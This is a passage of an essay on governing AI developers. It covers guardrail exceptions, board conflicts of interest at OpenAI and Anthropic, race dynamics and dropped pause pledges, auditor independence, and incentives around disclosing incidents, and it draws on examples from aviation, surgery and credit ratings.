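An expiry date on a guardrail exception protects a company only if the exception is harder to renew than to get. A company could send the first renewal to a more senior executive and treat the second as a proposal to change the rule, which directors would have to approve. Staff may respond by closing the exception and opening the same one under another name. Auditors should therefore count the total days each guardrail has been off across all exceptions.

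Even a determined organisation can return to old habits. NASA created a new safety office after the Challenger disaster. When it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators found that it had come to accept damage from falling foam, much as it had accepted damaged seals before Challenger.

### When approval becomes a form

Adding approvals can make this worse if people approve without thinking. The best evidence comes from surgery. In a study published in 2009, hospitals in eight cities adopted a short safety checklist, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent. A later study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths, although the hospitals reported using their checklists in nearly every operation. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the list was meant to prompt. The first study may also have overstated the benefit.

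To test whether airport screeners are paying attention, X-ray machines occasionally show them a false image of a weapon and record whether they notice. A developer could similarly put a few flawed requests in an approver's queue, such as one that cites an out-of-date sandbox test, and count how many the approver accepts. An approver who knows about this may start refusing harmless requests to protect their record, so the developer should also count unnecessary refusals.

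### Directors who gain from growth

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is also one of its largest owners. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with rights to further shares bringing the total to about $167 billion. The foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, so a 1 percent fall in the value of its shares would have cost it roughly 34 times what it gave away. It will also receive significantly more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

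OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this arrangement as aligning long-term incentives around "impact and growth". The nonprofit's directors have a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. But a director could believe that delaying a model would harm the mission by leaving less money for charity. The financial interest can therefore influence a safety decision even if no one acts selfishly.

Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. OpenAI says this is "to avoid fragmented governance", and directors who know the business well can ask better questions. They are also less likely to challenge a decision they have already made in their other role. Not For Private Gain complains that two new members of both boards run prominent OpenAI customers: David Vélez runs the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince runs the financial company BNY. The OpenAI Foundation values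 their experience of leading global institutions. A customer wants safe products but may also want the next model soon.

OpenAI has since separated the boards slightly. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and safety committee. Like the committee's chair, he can observe the business's board but has no vote there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15 percent over three years. Christiano does not seem afraid of upsetting investors, since he published this estimate on joining, but he and the committee's chair are still a small minority of the directors.

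Anthropic relies on a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Before the company's share filing, Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter wrote that a large enough majority of investors could remove these "mission guardians", a power they called a "kill switch", according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026).

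After the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees who could help overrule the trust have given up some of their own profit. Anthropic defends the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that the mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of that mission.

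Fried and Reiter think investors face less harm if the trust can be overridden, but they admit that an override may also weaken the trustees' work on safety. They worry that directors who answer to nobody will overreach. Their example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board decided in 2021 to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories. Its owner, Unilever, lost billions in market value, partly because of the dispute, and then transferred rights that let the sales continue.

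They see the same pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board reinstated him within days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, draws the opposite lesson. It blames "superstakeholders", the staff and business partners who own a share of future profits and push a company towards profit even when ordinary investors have little power. It also notes that Anthropic's stockholders can sue the trustees, but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

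The chapter explains the events of 2023 better, since the staff were mainly responsible for forcing the board to retreat. Taking power away from investors will not protect a safety decision if employees can lose a lot of money from it and quit. A company could pay safety directors in cash and give staff less of their pay in shares, but the directors may then take less interest in the business, and the staff may join a rival that offers more.

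### Warnings that become evidence

A written warning can help directors prevent harm, but it can also help plaintiffs sue them if they ignore it. Managers and lawyers may therefore prefer to deliver bad news orally. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found evidence of this in cybersecurity, from more than 60 interviews and two surveys. To keep opponents from using documents in court, lawyers running data breach investigations often limited or forbade written reports and told investigators not to recommend improvements, which made later attacks harder to prevent.

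Aviation has a partial remedy in American law, which keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages but allows its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer's analysis of why a control failed while leaving the logs available to victims. But companies would then have a reason to label awkward facts as analysis, and victims would have to pay their own experts to repeat the analysis.

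Directors can reduce the fear without a new law by recording how they responded to each warning, since a prompt response helps their defence.

### Rivals and the dropped pledge to pause

Competition can push a developer to hurry even when it would prefer to wait. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. The table shows the first developer's profit in millions, using invented figures. The same figures apply to the second.

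| | Rival waits a month | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a month | 50 | 20 |
| Launch now | 70 | 45 |

Launching now pays better whatever the rival does, so both launch and earn 45 each. If both had waited, each would have earned 50, because a month of testing prevents some costly accidents. The table leaves out harm to outsiders, which is another reason to wait.

Anthropic once committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This could be true, but even the least careful developer could use the same argument to justify continuing.

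OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but one careless company could still give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. A board could insist that directors, not the executives competing with the rival, decide whether the conditions are met.

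In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman agreed. The Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that to some critics the statements seemed meant to please investors before the companies sold shares. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down. Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level requires domestic and international coordination, but that developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down. OpenAI's pauses partly support him, but they followed public embarrassments and lasted only a few weeks.

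A joint slowdown needs someone to check that everyone complies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan an industry body to set standards for testing and incident reporting, without government oversight (Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*). David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law".

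Experience in other industries suggests that he is right unless members face consequences for poor performance. King and Lenox (2000) studied a voluntary environmental programme that American chemical companies set up with no real penalties, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and grades each plant. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs, and federal law makes all operators share the cost of a very large accident. Safety improved considerably, although government regulation became stricter at the same time. Copying this in AI could let the largest developers write rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

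### Auditors who need the client

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Bond ratings are a clear example, because Moody's started charging the companies it rated about four years before Standard & Poor's did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that during those years Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's began charging the companies too, its ratings rose to match.

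Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the effect of random assignment alone is hard to determine.

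AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let another body choose the auditor. However, few organisations can evaluate an advanced model, and an auditor chosen at random might need weeks just to learn the developer's systems. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on developers for access, so the arrangement would have to guarantee access as well as payment.

Whoever runs the fund also needs to be independent. The planned industry body would set auditors' qualifications, and Asianet Newsable reports that the body's possible scientific advisers include Christiano and Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive. Both know the subject well, but Barnes would be helping to set standards for METR and its competitors, and Christiano is a director of the nonprofit that controls one of the companies the auditors would examine.

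### The cost of being candid

OpenAI published a long account of the July attack, and California's attorney general has since sued the company. OpenAI may well deserve the lawsuit, but other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose, and may look more careful than one that searches them.

Suppose two developers each had 80 incidents last year. One searches thoroughly, finds 60 and publishes them. The other searches a small sample and finds 5. Newspapers will report that the first had 12 times as many incidents as the second, although both had 80. A law requiring both to publish how many runs they searched, and how, would make the comparison fairer. Developers might then search large numbers of harmless runs to lower their reported incident rate, so an outsider should choose part of the sample.

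Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about aviation mistakes and hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The programme has received more than two million reports. Some people report mainly to avoid a penalty, and the number of reports depends on how willing people are to report as well as on how often things go wrong.

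AI companies do not appear to have a shared programme like this. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Associated Press. OpenAI disputes the account two of them gave of their dismissals. A board could adopt the pilots' rule for its own staff, with no penalty for honest mistakes reported within ten days. The rule would have to exclude deliberate violations. Otherwise, a manager could switch off a guardrail, report it the next day and keep the bonus for finishing early.
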